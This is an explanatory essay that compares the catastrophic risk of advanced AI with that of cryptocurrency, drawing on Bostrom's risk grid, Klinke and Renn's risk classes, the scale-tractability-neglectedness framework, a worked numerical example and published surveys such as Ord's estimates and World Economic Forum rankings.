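# Comparing the catastrophic risk of advanced AI with that of cryptocurrency and other emerging technologies

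## What is being compared, and by which criteria

Global catastrophic risks are risks of severe harm worldwide. They include natural events, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, and dangers from human activity, such as nuclear war, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Since about 2000, writers on global catastrophe have ranked emerging technologies by the danger they pose, and advanced AI now usually stands at or near the top. Cryptocurrency, a kind of digital money that came into use in 2009, seldom appears in these rankings.

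Few people have compared the risks of AI and cryptocurrency directly. The main comparisons are a 2016 World Economic Forum survey, a handful of forum posts, and some essays by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Comparing the two therefore depends mostly on general criteria for judging risk, which philosophers, risk scholars and charity evaluators developed for other problems. Some of these criteria measure how bad or how likely an outcome would be, while others measure how much good an extra dollar would do, so two people can agree on every fact about AI and crypto and still rank them differently.

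### The technologies

Advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work, and the present systems that approach this. Developers train today's leading systems on very large amounts of text, images and computer code. These systems can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks using other programs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) examines six ways in which AI might cause a catastrophe: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyber attack; a sudden loss of human control; a gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. Unlike the weapons case, a loss of control does not require a person with bad intentions.

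A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers keep under common rules, so that no single party can rewrite it. Users announce payments to the network, some of the computers gather the payments into a block, and each new block includes a mathematical fingerprint of the block before it. Altering an old entry would change the fingerprint of its block and of every later block, and the other computers would reject the altered copy. Cryptocurrency, or crypto, which began with Bitcoin, is digital money that exists as entries on such a ledger and needs no central issuer to approve payments.

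A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves funds automatically. A lending contract, for example, keeps the borrower's collateral and sells it as soon as its price falls below a preset level. A stablecoin is a crypto token designed to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. To maintain that value, most issuers hold reserves, such as bank deposits and government debt, and promise to exchange each token for a dollar. If enough holders doubt the promise and try to cash in at once, the price can fall below a dollar, much as a bank can fail in a run.

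People who call AI or crypto "speculative" can mean two things. A technology may be speculative because it does not yet exist in mature form, as with molecular nanotechnology (the construction of machines atom by atom) or an AI system that would outdo people at all intellectual work. It may also be speculative because its price rests on bets about its future. Crypto is speculative in this second sense, since blockchains have run for more than fifteen years but the future value of the tokens is uncertain. AI can be speculative in both senses, since investors put money into AI companies partly in the hope of systems that nobody has built. The distinction matters for arguments from hype, because a collapse in share or token prices would be evidence that investors had bet badly, but only weak evidence about whether the technology, in mature form, could cause a catastrophe.

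### Catastrophic and existential risk

Authors use different thresholds for what counts as a catastrophe. Chin requires widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the world's social and political order. Chin treats existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, as a subset of catastrophic risks. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves defines an existential risk as the risk of an existential catastrophe, and lists nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and advanced AI among the technologies that arguably pose such risks today.

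The concept of existential risk owes its current form to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines it as a risk whose adverse outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. An outcome can therefore be existential even if nobody dies. A disaster that kills a great many people does not meet the definition if the survivors can recover.

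Eleven years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes into four classes. He defined them in terms of technological maturity, meaning a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

- In human extinction, humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never gets there, perhaps because civilisation collapses and does not recover, or collapses again and again.
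- In flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair.
- In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later destroys them.

Bostrom observed that most writers had concentrated on extinction, and he held that the other three classes of existential risk involve losses of comparable size. Including those classes slightly widens the comparison of AI with crypto. Crypto has no obvious way to kill everyone, but someone could still argue that it is an existential risk because it makes a lasting collapse or tyranny more likely. That argument would depend mainly on showing that the collapse or tyranny would last.

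### Bostrom's grid: scope, severity and probability

Bostrom's 2002 paper also introduced the most widely copied way of comparing risks. He described the size of a risk by its scope (how many people are at risk), its intensity (how badly each of them would be affected) and its probability. Scope can be personal, local or global. Intensity can be endurable (victims can recover or find ways of coping) or terminal (victims die or have their lives irreversibly crippled). Combining scope and intensity gives six categories. A stolen car is personal and endurable, and a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal.

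Bostrom classed global recessions, "even major ones", as endurable global risks, along with moderate global warming, damage to the ozone layer and a world war fought with conventional weapons. A crash in crypto prices that dragged down the world economy would therefore belong in the same category. Bostrom warned that "endurable" does not mean "acceptable", since a world war would be horrible and would kill many people, even though humanity could eventually recover.

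In the 2013 version, Bostrom made the scale finer. He renamed intensity "severity", added an imperceptible level below the endurable one, and called the top level "crushing", which covers death and any permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. He also added two levels of scope to the original three: trans-generational risks, which affect humanity for many generations, and pan-generational risks, which affect all or almost all future generations. An existential risk is now one that is both crushing and pan-generational. This makes the role of time clearer, since a global tyranny would qualify if it never ended but not if it lasted only a few years.

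A third axis is probability, which Bostrom defined subjectively as the degree of belief that a reasonable person should hold given the available evidence. His example is the first atomic bomb test, which some people at the time feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because nobody could yet be sure. Much of the risk from AI is subjective in this sense. In 2013 he wrote that most of the existential risk of the next century may lie in "rather speculative scenarios", meaning ones that involve technology that does not exist yet, and that no statistical method can give these a precise probability. He added that a risk is not negligible merely because it is hard to quantify.

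To show how much worse the X box is than its neighbours, Bostrom borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Parfit thought the greater difference was between the two wars, because only the second prevents all later generations from existing. He believed most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. Bostrom calculated that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, it could hold at least 10^16 human lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives, or a hundred million.

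This result depends on Bostrom's stated assumptions that lives have positive value, that this value adds up from person to person, and that it does not matter when a life takes place or whether the person exists yet. Many people reject the last assumption. They may think they owe more to the living than to people who might never be born, and for them the difference between Parfit's two wars shrinks to roughly the difference between 99% and 100% of people dying. Extinction remains the worst outcome on either view, since it includes the death of everyone now alive. Counting future generations lowers the probability at which the risk stops mattering.

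Bostrom's claim that existential risks are more serious than all others holds "for any fixed probability", so the grid alone cannot be used to compare an unlikely catastrophe in the X box with a likely one in an endurable box. Someone who thinks a crypto crash is probable and an AI catastrophe remote has to make that comparison by multiplying probability by harm.

### Klinke and Renn: persistence, reversibility, delay

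Regulators rarely deal in extinction, and they weigh several features of a risk that Bostrom's axes leave out. In 2002 Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn, two scholars of risk policy, set out a longer list in *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management*. It begins with the two standard quantities, the extent of damage and the probability of occurrence, and adds seven more:

- Incertitude covers everything that makes the first two quantities unsure, from statistical error to plain ignorance.
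- Ubiquity is how widely the damage would spread in space.
- Persistence is how long it would last.
- Reversibility is whether anyone could restore the situation that existed before.
- Delay is the time between the triggering event and the damage.
- Violation of equity is the mismatch between those who enjoy the benefits and those who bear the risk.
- Potential for mobilisation is the likelihood that the risk will provoke social conflict and public protest.

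From combinations of these criteria Klinke and Renn built six classes of risk, which they named after figures and objects in Greek mythology.

| Class | What marks it out | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | Very large damage, low probability, both fairly well known | Nuclear power plants, large dams |
| Cyclops | Large damage of roughly known extent, unknown probability | Earthquakes |
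| Pythia | Damage and probability both uncertain | A runaway greenhouse effect |
| Pandora's box | Widespread, persistent and irreversible effects | Long-lived organic pollutants |
| Cassandra | High probability and large damage, but after a long delay | Human-caused climate change |
| Medusa | Little danger in the experts' view, great public alarm | Electromagnetic fields |

The classes call for three kinds of response. For Damocles and Cyclops, authorities can calculate at least the possible damage, so they can try to reduce it or find out how probable it is. Pythia and Pandora's box call for precaution, which means containing the source, limiting its spread, and watching for early signs of harm. The public underrates the slow danger of Cassandra and overrates the small danger of Medusa, so the response to both is to discuss the risks and build trust.

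On the definitions alone, the worst outcomes of advanced AI look like Pythia, since neither their extent nor their probability is well known. A crash in crypto prices is closer to Cyclops, because the total value of all tokens sets a rough ceiling on what their holders can lose directly, but nobody can predict when a crash will happen. Someone who believes that public alarm about AI far exceeds the real danger would put AI under Medusa instead. Much of the dispute about whether fear of AI is hype can be restated as a dispute over whether AI belongs with Pythia or Medusa. This helps a little, because the two classes call for opposite policies.

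Comparisons like these usually give too little attention to the delay before harm appears. A price crash is visible within hours, whereas a gradual loss of control over AI systems, one of the six risks in Chin's paper, might do its damage long after anyone could have stopped it. Such a risk would fall between the Pythia and Cassandra classes.

In *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, Klinke and Renn (2006) extended their earlier criteria and classes to systemic risks, whose effects spread beyond the area where the damage starts. Financial risks are the standard example, since losses in one market can force sales in another. Chin makes a related distinction between first-order and second-order effects of AI. If automation caused mass unemployment, the political breakdown that might follow would be a second-order effect. A fair comparison of AI with crypto has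 to count such effects for both or for neither. If it includes wars that AI might help to start, it also has to include crypto's indirect effects, not only the money that its holders lost.

### Irreversible harm and irreversible spread

In debates about technology, "irreversible" can describe either harm that destroys something nobody can restore or the spread of a technology that nobody can take back out of circulation. Klinke and Renn's criterion of reversibility and the permanence in Bostrom's definition of existential risk both concern harm.

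How easily a dangerous technology spreads is a separate question from how much harm it can do. Bostrom's 2002 paper gives the example of Australian researchers who, while trying to design a contraceptive virus for mice, accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect humans, and the direct harm was small. But the researchers published their work in the open literature, and Bostrom doubted that anyone could contain knowledge from open research of this kind, however dangerous it proved. Nuclear weapons could do irreversible harm on an enormous scale, but their spread is easier to monitor because a state needs rare radioactive isotopes and large, easily identifiable plants to build them, and inspectors can look for these.

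Cryptocurrency is hard to remove once it has spread, but people can mostly repair the harm it does. A government can close the exchanges where people buy and sell tokens, but a large blockchain has no head office to shut, and thousands of computers in many countries hold copies of it. The losses are mainly financial. They can ruin individuals, and a victim of theft usually cannot have a blockchain payment cancelled. But an economy can recover from such losses, as economies have from earlier financial crises.

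Whether an AI release can be reversed depends on how the developer releases the system. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can copy them and no one can recall them. Chin reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse among the marks of a systemic risk.

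Irreversible spread matters because it lengthens the world's exposure to a technology's risks, but it is not itself a catastrophe. Suppose that a technology carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year and that nobody can withdraw it. Over a century, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. If governments could withdraw the technology after ten years, the chance would be about 1%. Crypto's spread may be as irreversible as that of any technology on the lists, but this alone doesn't show that crypto would do anything irreversible to the world. How far governments can still limit the spread of AI or crypto is an empirical question, and the answer matters more for setting priorities than for judging how dangerous either technology is.

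### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

The criteria so far describe how dangerous a risk is. A donor or a government also wants to know where extra effort would do the most good. Bostrom touched on this in 2002, when he wrote that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if our actions can make its probability significantly greater or smaller. Effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good, have turned this idea into a formula.

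Holden Karnofsky developed the idea around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a project that looked for promising causes for donors and later became the foundation Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *ITN framework* (the letters stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness). The fullest guide to its use is 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. 80,000 Hours is a careers-advice organisation in the same movement, and it calls the factors scale, solvability and neglectedness:

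- Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem.
- Solvability, or tractability, is the fraction of the problem that a doubling of the effort would solve.
- Neglectedness is how few resources already go to the problem.

Written as ratios, they multiply to the quantity that a donor cares about:

**good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)**

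Multiplying the three ratios cancels "% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources", leaving good done per extra dollar. Neglect counts in favour of a cause because of the third ratio, the % increase in resources per extra dollar. Another $1 million is a 100% increase for a problem on which the world spends $1 million a year, but only a 0.1% increase for one on which it spends $1 billion.

Because the factors vary enormously between problems, 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale, on which two extra points mean a factor of ten. Adding the three scores is therefore equivalent to multiplying the factors. A problem with annual spending of $100 million scores 6 for neglectedness, and one with $10 billion, 2. A problem scores 6 for solvability if doubling the effort would solve 10% of it, and 0 if doubling would solve only 0.01%. Ageing shows why all three factors are necessary.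 It accounts for almost two thirds of ill health worldwide and few institutes work on its causes, but many scientists think those causes are very hard to treat, which counts against working on them now.

The framework has weak points, some of which 80,000 Hours mentions. A narrow problem tends to score better than a broad one, so an advocate can raise a cause's score by defining it narrowly, for example as "runs on stablecoins" rather than "cryptocurrency", or "theft of AI model weights" rather than "AI". Neglect counts in a problem's favor only if other people neglect it for bad reasons. Indirect effort is hard to count, and it is large for both technologies, because police forces and financial regulators deal with crypto as part of their ordinary work and AI companies have commercial reasons to make their products reliable. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort and adjusts for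 indirect effort in the solvability score.

The formula is also open to an objection in principle, because its middle terms cancel to leave the good done per dollar, which anyone who can estimate all three factors could have estimated directly. The practical defence is that, for a problem such as AI safety, people find it easier to guess the size of the problem, the money already spent and the effect of doubling it separately than to guess the value of the next thousand dollars in one step. The formula also suits problems with diminishing returns, where each further dollar achieves less than the one before. William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed a variant that also covers constant or increasing returns. It replaces neglectedness with "leverage", the effect that existing work has on the value of additional work.

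### A worked example

These criteria can rank the same technologies differently. For example, a hypothetical technology A could kill all 8 billion people now alive, while technology B could not kill anyone directly but has a 50% chance of causing a $1 trillion economic loss. A and B do not represent AI and cryptocurrency, and the figures are invented.

Comparing A and B requires a common unit. Suppose that one life counts as equal to $10 million, which is near the value US agencies use when they weigh the costs of safety rules. The expected loss from B is 0.5 × $1 trillion = $500 billion, which is equivalent to 50,000 expected deaths. The expected number of deaths from A is 8 billion multiplied by its probability, p. The two are equal when p = 50,000 / 8 billion, or 1 in 160,000, so A ranks above B on expected deaths unless its probability is lower than that.

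The break-even probability changes less than one might expect when the inputs change. If a life counts for $1 million instead of $10 million, B is equivalent to 500,000 deaths and the break-even probability rises to 1 in 16,000. If a life counts for $10 million but B threatens $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, it rises to 1 in 1,600. The 80,000 Hours scoring table provides a third exchange rate, since it gives the same score to adding $1 trillion a year to world output as to cutting the risk of extinction by 0.01%. At that rate, an expected loss of $500 billion a year would match an extinction risk of 1 in 20,000. B's loss happens only once, so the table would rate B lower than that. 80,000 Hours calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain. Counting future generations lowers the break-even probability, and by much more. With Bostrom's 10^16 lives at stake, A outranks B at any probability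 above 1 in 200 billion. At such low probabilities, the ranking depends almost entirely on whether one trusts a calculation whose inputs nobody can check.

Now suppose that A's catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. A then causes 8 million expected deaths and is 160 times as dangerous as B. Suppose also that the world spends $100 million a year on each problem, so the two are equally neglected, but that B is far easier to reduce.

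| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the worst happens | 8 billion deaths | $1 trillion loss |
| Probability | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Expected deaths or equivalent | 8,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Present spending per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Share of the risk that a doubling of spending removes | 0.01% | 10% |
| Expected deaths that an extra $1 million averts | 8 | 50 |

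The last row follows from the formula. An extra $1 million is 1% of present spending, so if returns are roughly proportional over small steps, it achieves a hundredth of what a doubling would. For B that is 0.1% of 50,000, or 50. For A it is 0.0001% of 8 million, or 8. The next dollar does about six times as much good if it goes to B, so a donor who cares only about saving lives should give it to B. A is still 160 times as dangerous as B, so we can't infer which danger is greater from where the next dollar should go, or the reverse.

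The reversal depends on a large gap in tractability, however. In the table, B is 1,000 times as tractable as A. If the gap were 100, so that doubling the spending on A removed 0.1% of the risk, an extra $1 million would avert 80 expected deaths from A, and A would come first again. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (Kwa, 2022) starts from a similar dispute, in which one person grants that a cause is 300 times larger than another but replies that it may be 100 times less tractable. Kwa considers even a 100-fold gap a very strong claim, because it implies that the smaller problem is unusually tractable, that returns depart strongly from the logarithmic pattern, or that nobody has a feasible plan for the larger problem.

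The reason is that, with logarithmic returns, each doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem. If a doubling solves 10%, ten doublings, or about a thousand times the present resources, solve all of it. If a doubling solves 0.01%, as in the table, a full solution takes 10,000 doublings, more than any civilisation could ever supply. Giving A such a low score therefore amounts to claiming that more money of the present kind will not solve the problem at all. That may be true of some risks, but it has to be argued for, and calling the problem "speculative" is not enough.

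### How the threshold changes the ranking

Many rankings compare technologies by how likely each is to cause a catastrophe above some fixed size, rather than by expected harm. The choice of size can determine the order in advance.

Which of the two invented technologies is more likely to cause a catastrophe depends on how a survey defines the word. If a catastrophe is any event that causes at least $100 billion in losses, B's crash counts, since it would be ten times that size. B then has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe and A has a 0.1% chance. B is 500 times as likely to cause one, and a newspaper could accurately report that experts consider B the likelier source of disaster. If a catastrophe is instead the death of at least 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, A's chance is still 0.1%, because its catastrophe would kill everyone, but B's is zero. Under this definition, a financial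 crash of any size or likelihood would count only if somebody showed how it would go on to kill hundreds of millions through war or famine.

Whether a crypto crash counts as catastrophic also depends on which verbal definition is used. A crash would not meet the death criterion in Chin's definition, but it might qualify as a severe disruption of the global order. It would not meet Bostrom's definition of existential risk, because the world could recover. Crypto therefore rarely appears in rankings of catastrophic risk partly because the rankings set a high threshold.

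A money threshold also needs a definition of loss, particularly for crypto. When a token's price falls, its holders become poorer on paper by the full amount, but people who sold earlier keep their gains, and the world's farms, factories and skills are unchanged. A $100 billion fall in market value can therefore leave world output almost unchanged, unlike an earthquake that destroys $100 billion worth of buildings. If a survey does not specify which kind of loss to count, its answers will mix estimates of the two.

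High thresholds also distort the comparison. If an event must kill 10% of humanity to count as a catastrophe, an engineered pandemic that killed 700 million people would be ignored, and a technology that could cause several such pandemics would rank the same as a harmless one.

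## What the published rankings say about AI, blockchain and other technologies

Most of the well-known rankings set a high threshold for harm, such as human extinction, and the earliest ones appeared before cryptocurrency existed. The main exception is a survey from autumn 2016, in which the World Economic Forum asked the same people the same questions about AI and blockchain, with a much lower threshold than extinction.

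### Lists from before Bitcoin

In April 2000 *Wired* magazine published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy named genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as the great dangers of the new century, and under robotics he included machines more intelligent than people. He thought the three as a group were more dangerous than the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century, but he did not rank them against one another. Engineered organisms, microscopic machines and robots might copy themselves, so a single release could spread without further help. Small groups or even individuals might also build them from knowledge and ordinary equipment, which is not true of nuclear weapons. Joy gave no probabilities of his own, though he quoted the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of at least a 30% risk of human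 extinction. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work.

Crypto meets only one of Joy's two criteria, easy access. Anyone with a computer can join a blockchain or issue a token, which makes crypto as accessible as the technologies in his worst cases. It does not meet the other criterion, self-replication, because a blockchain spreads only as far as people choose to run its software, and the data it copies is a record of payments.

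In the 2002 paper that introduced the grid of scope and intensity, Bostrom also ranked "bangs", his term for sudden disasters that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth, in rough order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and nuclear war second, followed by the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and someone shuts it down. A badly programmed superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds people in every intellectual field) came fourth and a genetically engineered pathogen fifth. Natural disease and asteroids were near the bottom. Bostrom offered this order only as a basis for discussion, but he was more definite about the total probability of an existential disaster, which he thought it misguided to put below 25%.

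Six years later, in July 2008, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom circulated a questionnaire at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. They published the median answers as *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. For each of eight dangers, participants estimated the chance that it would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone before 2100.

| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
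|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

Superintelligent AI and nanotechnology weapons tie for first place as extinction risks, but AI ranks seventh out of eight, below nuclear terrorism, as a risk of a million deaths. The participants' median estimates for AI are the same for a billion deaths and for extinction, so they apparently expected a large-scale AI catastrophe to kill everyone. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for a million deaths suggests, very roughly, that about half of the AI disasters that killed a million people would go on to kill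 everyone, compared with fewer than one in a thousand natural pandemics. AI's place near the top of such lists therefore depends heavily on ranking by extinction risk.

The survey was informal, and Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers not to put much weight on it. People who attend a conference on catastrophe probably worry about it more than other scholars do. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, which would push the medians up if some people left a blank to mean zero. Nobody at the conference could have rated Bitcoin, because its design came out three months later.

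### Ord's probabilities

The most quoted table of existential risks is in *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with humanity's) and about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. He gave about 1 in 1,000 for each of nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and about 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks together. He estimated the total risk at about 1 in 6. Nanotechnology, which ranked joint first in 2008, has no row of its own in Ord's table.

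These figures are Ord's own judgements after reading the evidence, and they already allow for the efforts he expected people to make against each risk. He thought any of them could easily be three times too high or too low. With that margin, the risk from AI could be anywhere from about 1 in 30 to 1 in 3, and the risk from engineered pandemics from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. The two ranges overlap, so Ord's table is only weak evidence that AI is riskier than engineered pandemics. It is much stronger evidence that both are riskier than nuclear war, which would reach only about 1 in 330 at the top of its range. These comparisons all depend on Ord's estimates, and forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave much lower ones.

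In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord described how the evidence had changed but did not draw up a second table. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. He found changes in both directions for pandemics and AI. The most powerful AI systems had turned out to be language models trained on human writing, which made some older fears less pressing, but companies were now racing one another to build them.

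The table in *The Precipice* has no row for cryptocurrency, which was eleven years old when the book appeared. Two rows cover risks that Ord did not estimate separately: 1 in 50 for other risks from human activity and 1 in 30 for those that nobody has foreseen. A catastrophe that began with crypto would have to fall under one of these, but the table doesn't show how much of either figure, if any, is due to crypto.

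### AI beside blockchain in the 2016 survey

The World Economic Forum surveys its network every year for a report on global risks, and in 2016 it added questions about 12 emerging technologies. *The Global Risks Report 2017* (2017) gives the full method and most of the results. Between 7 September and 15 October 2016, the Forum collected 989 responses from leaders in business, government, universities and charities, and from members of the Institute of Risk Management. It dropped those less than half complete, which left 745. About 47% of these respondents worked in business and 9% in universities. The most common field of expertise was economics, at 36%, while 16% named technology. The respondents probably knew what worries large organisations, but few can have been specialists in AI or cryptography.

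For each technology, the Forum asked respondents how likely it was "to bring severe negative consequences within the next 10 years". It asked the same about "significant benefits", and also asked how confident they were in their answers. Respondents rated likelihood on a scale from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely), and the Forum attached a range of probabilities to each point. It then took a simple average over everyone who had answered both likelihood questions.

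The scores measure likelihood, and the only guide to the size of the harm is the word "severe", so someone who expected AI to put millions of people out of work could give the same answer as someone who expected it to kill everyone. The averages suggest that people read "severe" loosely. Across the 12 technologies, which include 3D printing and virtual reality, the average for harm was 3.8, which the World Economic Forum equates with a likelihood of 25% to 45%. Few respondents could have meant that a typical item on that list had a one-in-three chance of killing several million people within ten years. The average for benefits was 5.6, or 55% to 75%, and no technology scored higher for harm than for benefits.

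The World Economic Forum treated AI and robotics as one technology, which ranked first for harm. *AI, robotics provide greatest benefits and greatest risks* (Gilbert, 2017) reports that it also ranked first for benefits. *What new technologies carry the biggest risks?*, a Forum article on the results, lists the main worries about AI as lost jobs and the choices a self-driving car might have to make in a crash. The full report mentions the fear that a superintelligence might threaten humanity's existence, but only as the view of "some serious thinkers". AI's first place in 2016 is therefore not evidence that 745 leaders expected an existential catastrophe.

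Blockchain's scores are harder to determine because the Forum published the scores of individual technologies only as points on a chart. Oliver Wyman's *Emerging Technologies* redraws the chart, also without individual scores, but gives averages of 5.56 for benefits and 3.8 for harm. The Forum's article places blockchain in the quadrant for above-average harm and below-average benefits, so its harm score must have been above 3.8, and its benefit score below 5.56 but no lower than its harm score. The article mentions blockchain only after geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), which had the fourth-highest harm score, so blockchain probably ranked fifth or lower for harm. The differences between technologies were small, since the axes of Oliver Wyman's chart run only from 3.0 to 6.0.

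The World Economic Forum's own article *Do you understand the risks of technological progress?* (2017) seems to contradict this. It describes geoengineering as "out on its own" in the quadrant for high harm and low benefits. This most likely means that geoengineering's point was far from the others, because the article also describes networked sensors as having a similar mix of high harm and low benefits. Blockchain was probably in the quadrant too, but closer to the average.

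The World Economic Forum also found that respondents tended to feel least sure of their answers about technologies in this quadrant. Blockchain's above-average score may therefore reflect unfamiliarity as much as considered fear. The survey also defined blockchain broadly, as distributed ledgers in general, and mentioned cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin only as one use. Some respondents may have been rating Bitcoin, while others had in mind banks' plans to settle trades on a private ledger.

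### Blockchain's fourth place for need of governance

People are most likely to quote this survey for ranking blockchain fourth among the technologies most in need of better governance. The World Economic Forum (2016) announced the result in a press release on 12 November 2016. It gave the sample as nearly 900 experts, presumably before it had removed the incomplete questionnaires. Respondents had to choose three of the 12 technologies. The Forum defined governance as the rules, norms, standards and institutions that help people get the most benefit from a technology with the least harm.

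The table sets the first eight places for governance beside the Forum's account of each technology's harm and benefits.

| Place for need of governance | Technology | Harm | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI and robotics | Above average | Above average |
| 2 | Biotechnologies | Above average | Above average |
| 3 | Energy capture, storage and transmission | Low | High |
| 4 | Blockchain and distributed ledger | Above average | Below average |
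| 5 | Geoengineering | Above average | Below average |
| 6 | Neurotechnologies | Average | Average |
| 7 | Linked sensors | Above average | Below average |
| 8 | New computing technologies | Above average | Above average |

Energy technology ranked third for governance even though respondents thought it had the best balance of benefits over harm of all 12 technologies. People evidently chose some technologies because they would be more likely to succeed with good rules, as electricity grids need common standards. A high governance ranking therefore does not show that respondents thought a technology was dangerous. Blockchain may have ranked just behind energy because people feared it or because they wanted legal certainty for it.

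Fourth place was also far behind the leaders. More than 40% of respondents chose AI and robotics, and more than 40% chose biotechnologies. If every respondent named three technologies, the 12 percentages add up to 300, which leaves less than 220 for the other ten technologies, an average of less than 22% each. The ranking reflects opinion before the crypto boom of 2017 and six years before the release of ChatGPT, and the Forum's 2026 survey did not repeat it with the same 12 technologies.

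In another 2016 question, which comes closer to measuring danger, the Forum asked which three technologies would most increase the likelihood or impact of each of five groups of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological). Respondents named AI and robotics most often overall, and also most often for economic, geopolitical and technological risks. They chose AI ahead of blockchain even for economic risks, where a financial technology might be expected to rank high.

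### The Forum's 2026 ranking

For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked about 33 global risks, most of them types of event rather than technologies. It collected answers in August and September 2025 and used 1,302 responses. Of those respondents, 1,105 scored the severity of at least one risk from 1 to 7, over the next two years and over the next ten. The Forum defined severity as the likely impact on the world's population, economy or environmental resources. Its 2016 question about technologies measured likelihood instead, so AI's places in the two surveys can't be read as a trend.

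| Risk | Place over two years | Place over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30 | 5 |
| Asset bubble burst | 18 | 27 |
| Economic downturn | 11 | 24 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | 26 | 2 |

The bursting of an asset bubble ranks 12 places above AI over two years but 22 places below it over ten, so each side of the argument about AI and crypto could cite the ranking that supports it. AI's pattern resembles that of biodiversity loss, which respondents also consider a minor threat now and a very serious one later. They seem to place AI partly in what Klinke and Renn call the Cassandra class, which covers large but delayed harms.

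According to the World Economic Forum, respondents may have ranked AI low over two years because they regard its harms as distant, or as part of other risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. The low ranking therefore does not necessarily mean that they expect AI to be harmless until 2028. A separate question slightly supports the explanation that they count AI's harms under other risks. When the Forum asked which single risk was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, AI came eighth, with 4% of the answers, or about 50 people. A small group can therefore be very worried about AI in the short term while the average respondent gives it a low score for severity. The Forum attributes AI's high ranking over ten years to anxiety about labour markets, societies and security, which again is a broader concern than extinction.

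Cryptocurrency is not listed separately among the 33 risks. The World Economic Forum mentions it only in its definition of an asset bubble burst, as an example alongside housing prices and stock markets. In such a burst, prices become increasingly disconnected from the real economy and then fall sharply. The risk's eighteenth place therefore covers all asset bubbles together. It rose seven places from the previous year, and some of the respondents who rated it higher may have been thinking of shares in AI companies.

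Other crypto-related harms fall under headings that do not name crypto. "Crime and illicit economic activity" includes money laundering and sanctions evasion, and "cyber insecurity" includes ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Respondents worried about these uses of crypto would have expressed that concern there. Crime and illicit economic activity ranks 29th in the ten-year ranking, after falling 14 places. The separate entry for "frontier technologies" lists brain-computer interfaces, biotechnology, geoengineering and quantum computing as examples, but not blockchain.

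Crypto's lack of an entry in the World Economic Forum's list of global risks has more to do with how the Forum groups risks than with its threshold for including them. The Forum lists the bursting of an asset bubble once, whatever the asset, while AI has its own entry. It counts as a global risk any possible event or condition that would harm a significant proportion of the world's economic output, population or natural resources, and a financial crisis can meet that standard without killing anyone. Respondents could nominate risks they thought were missing from the list.

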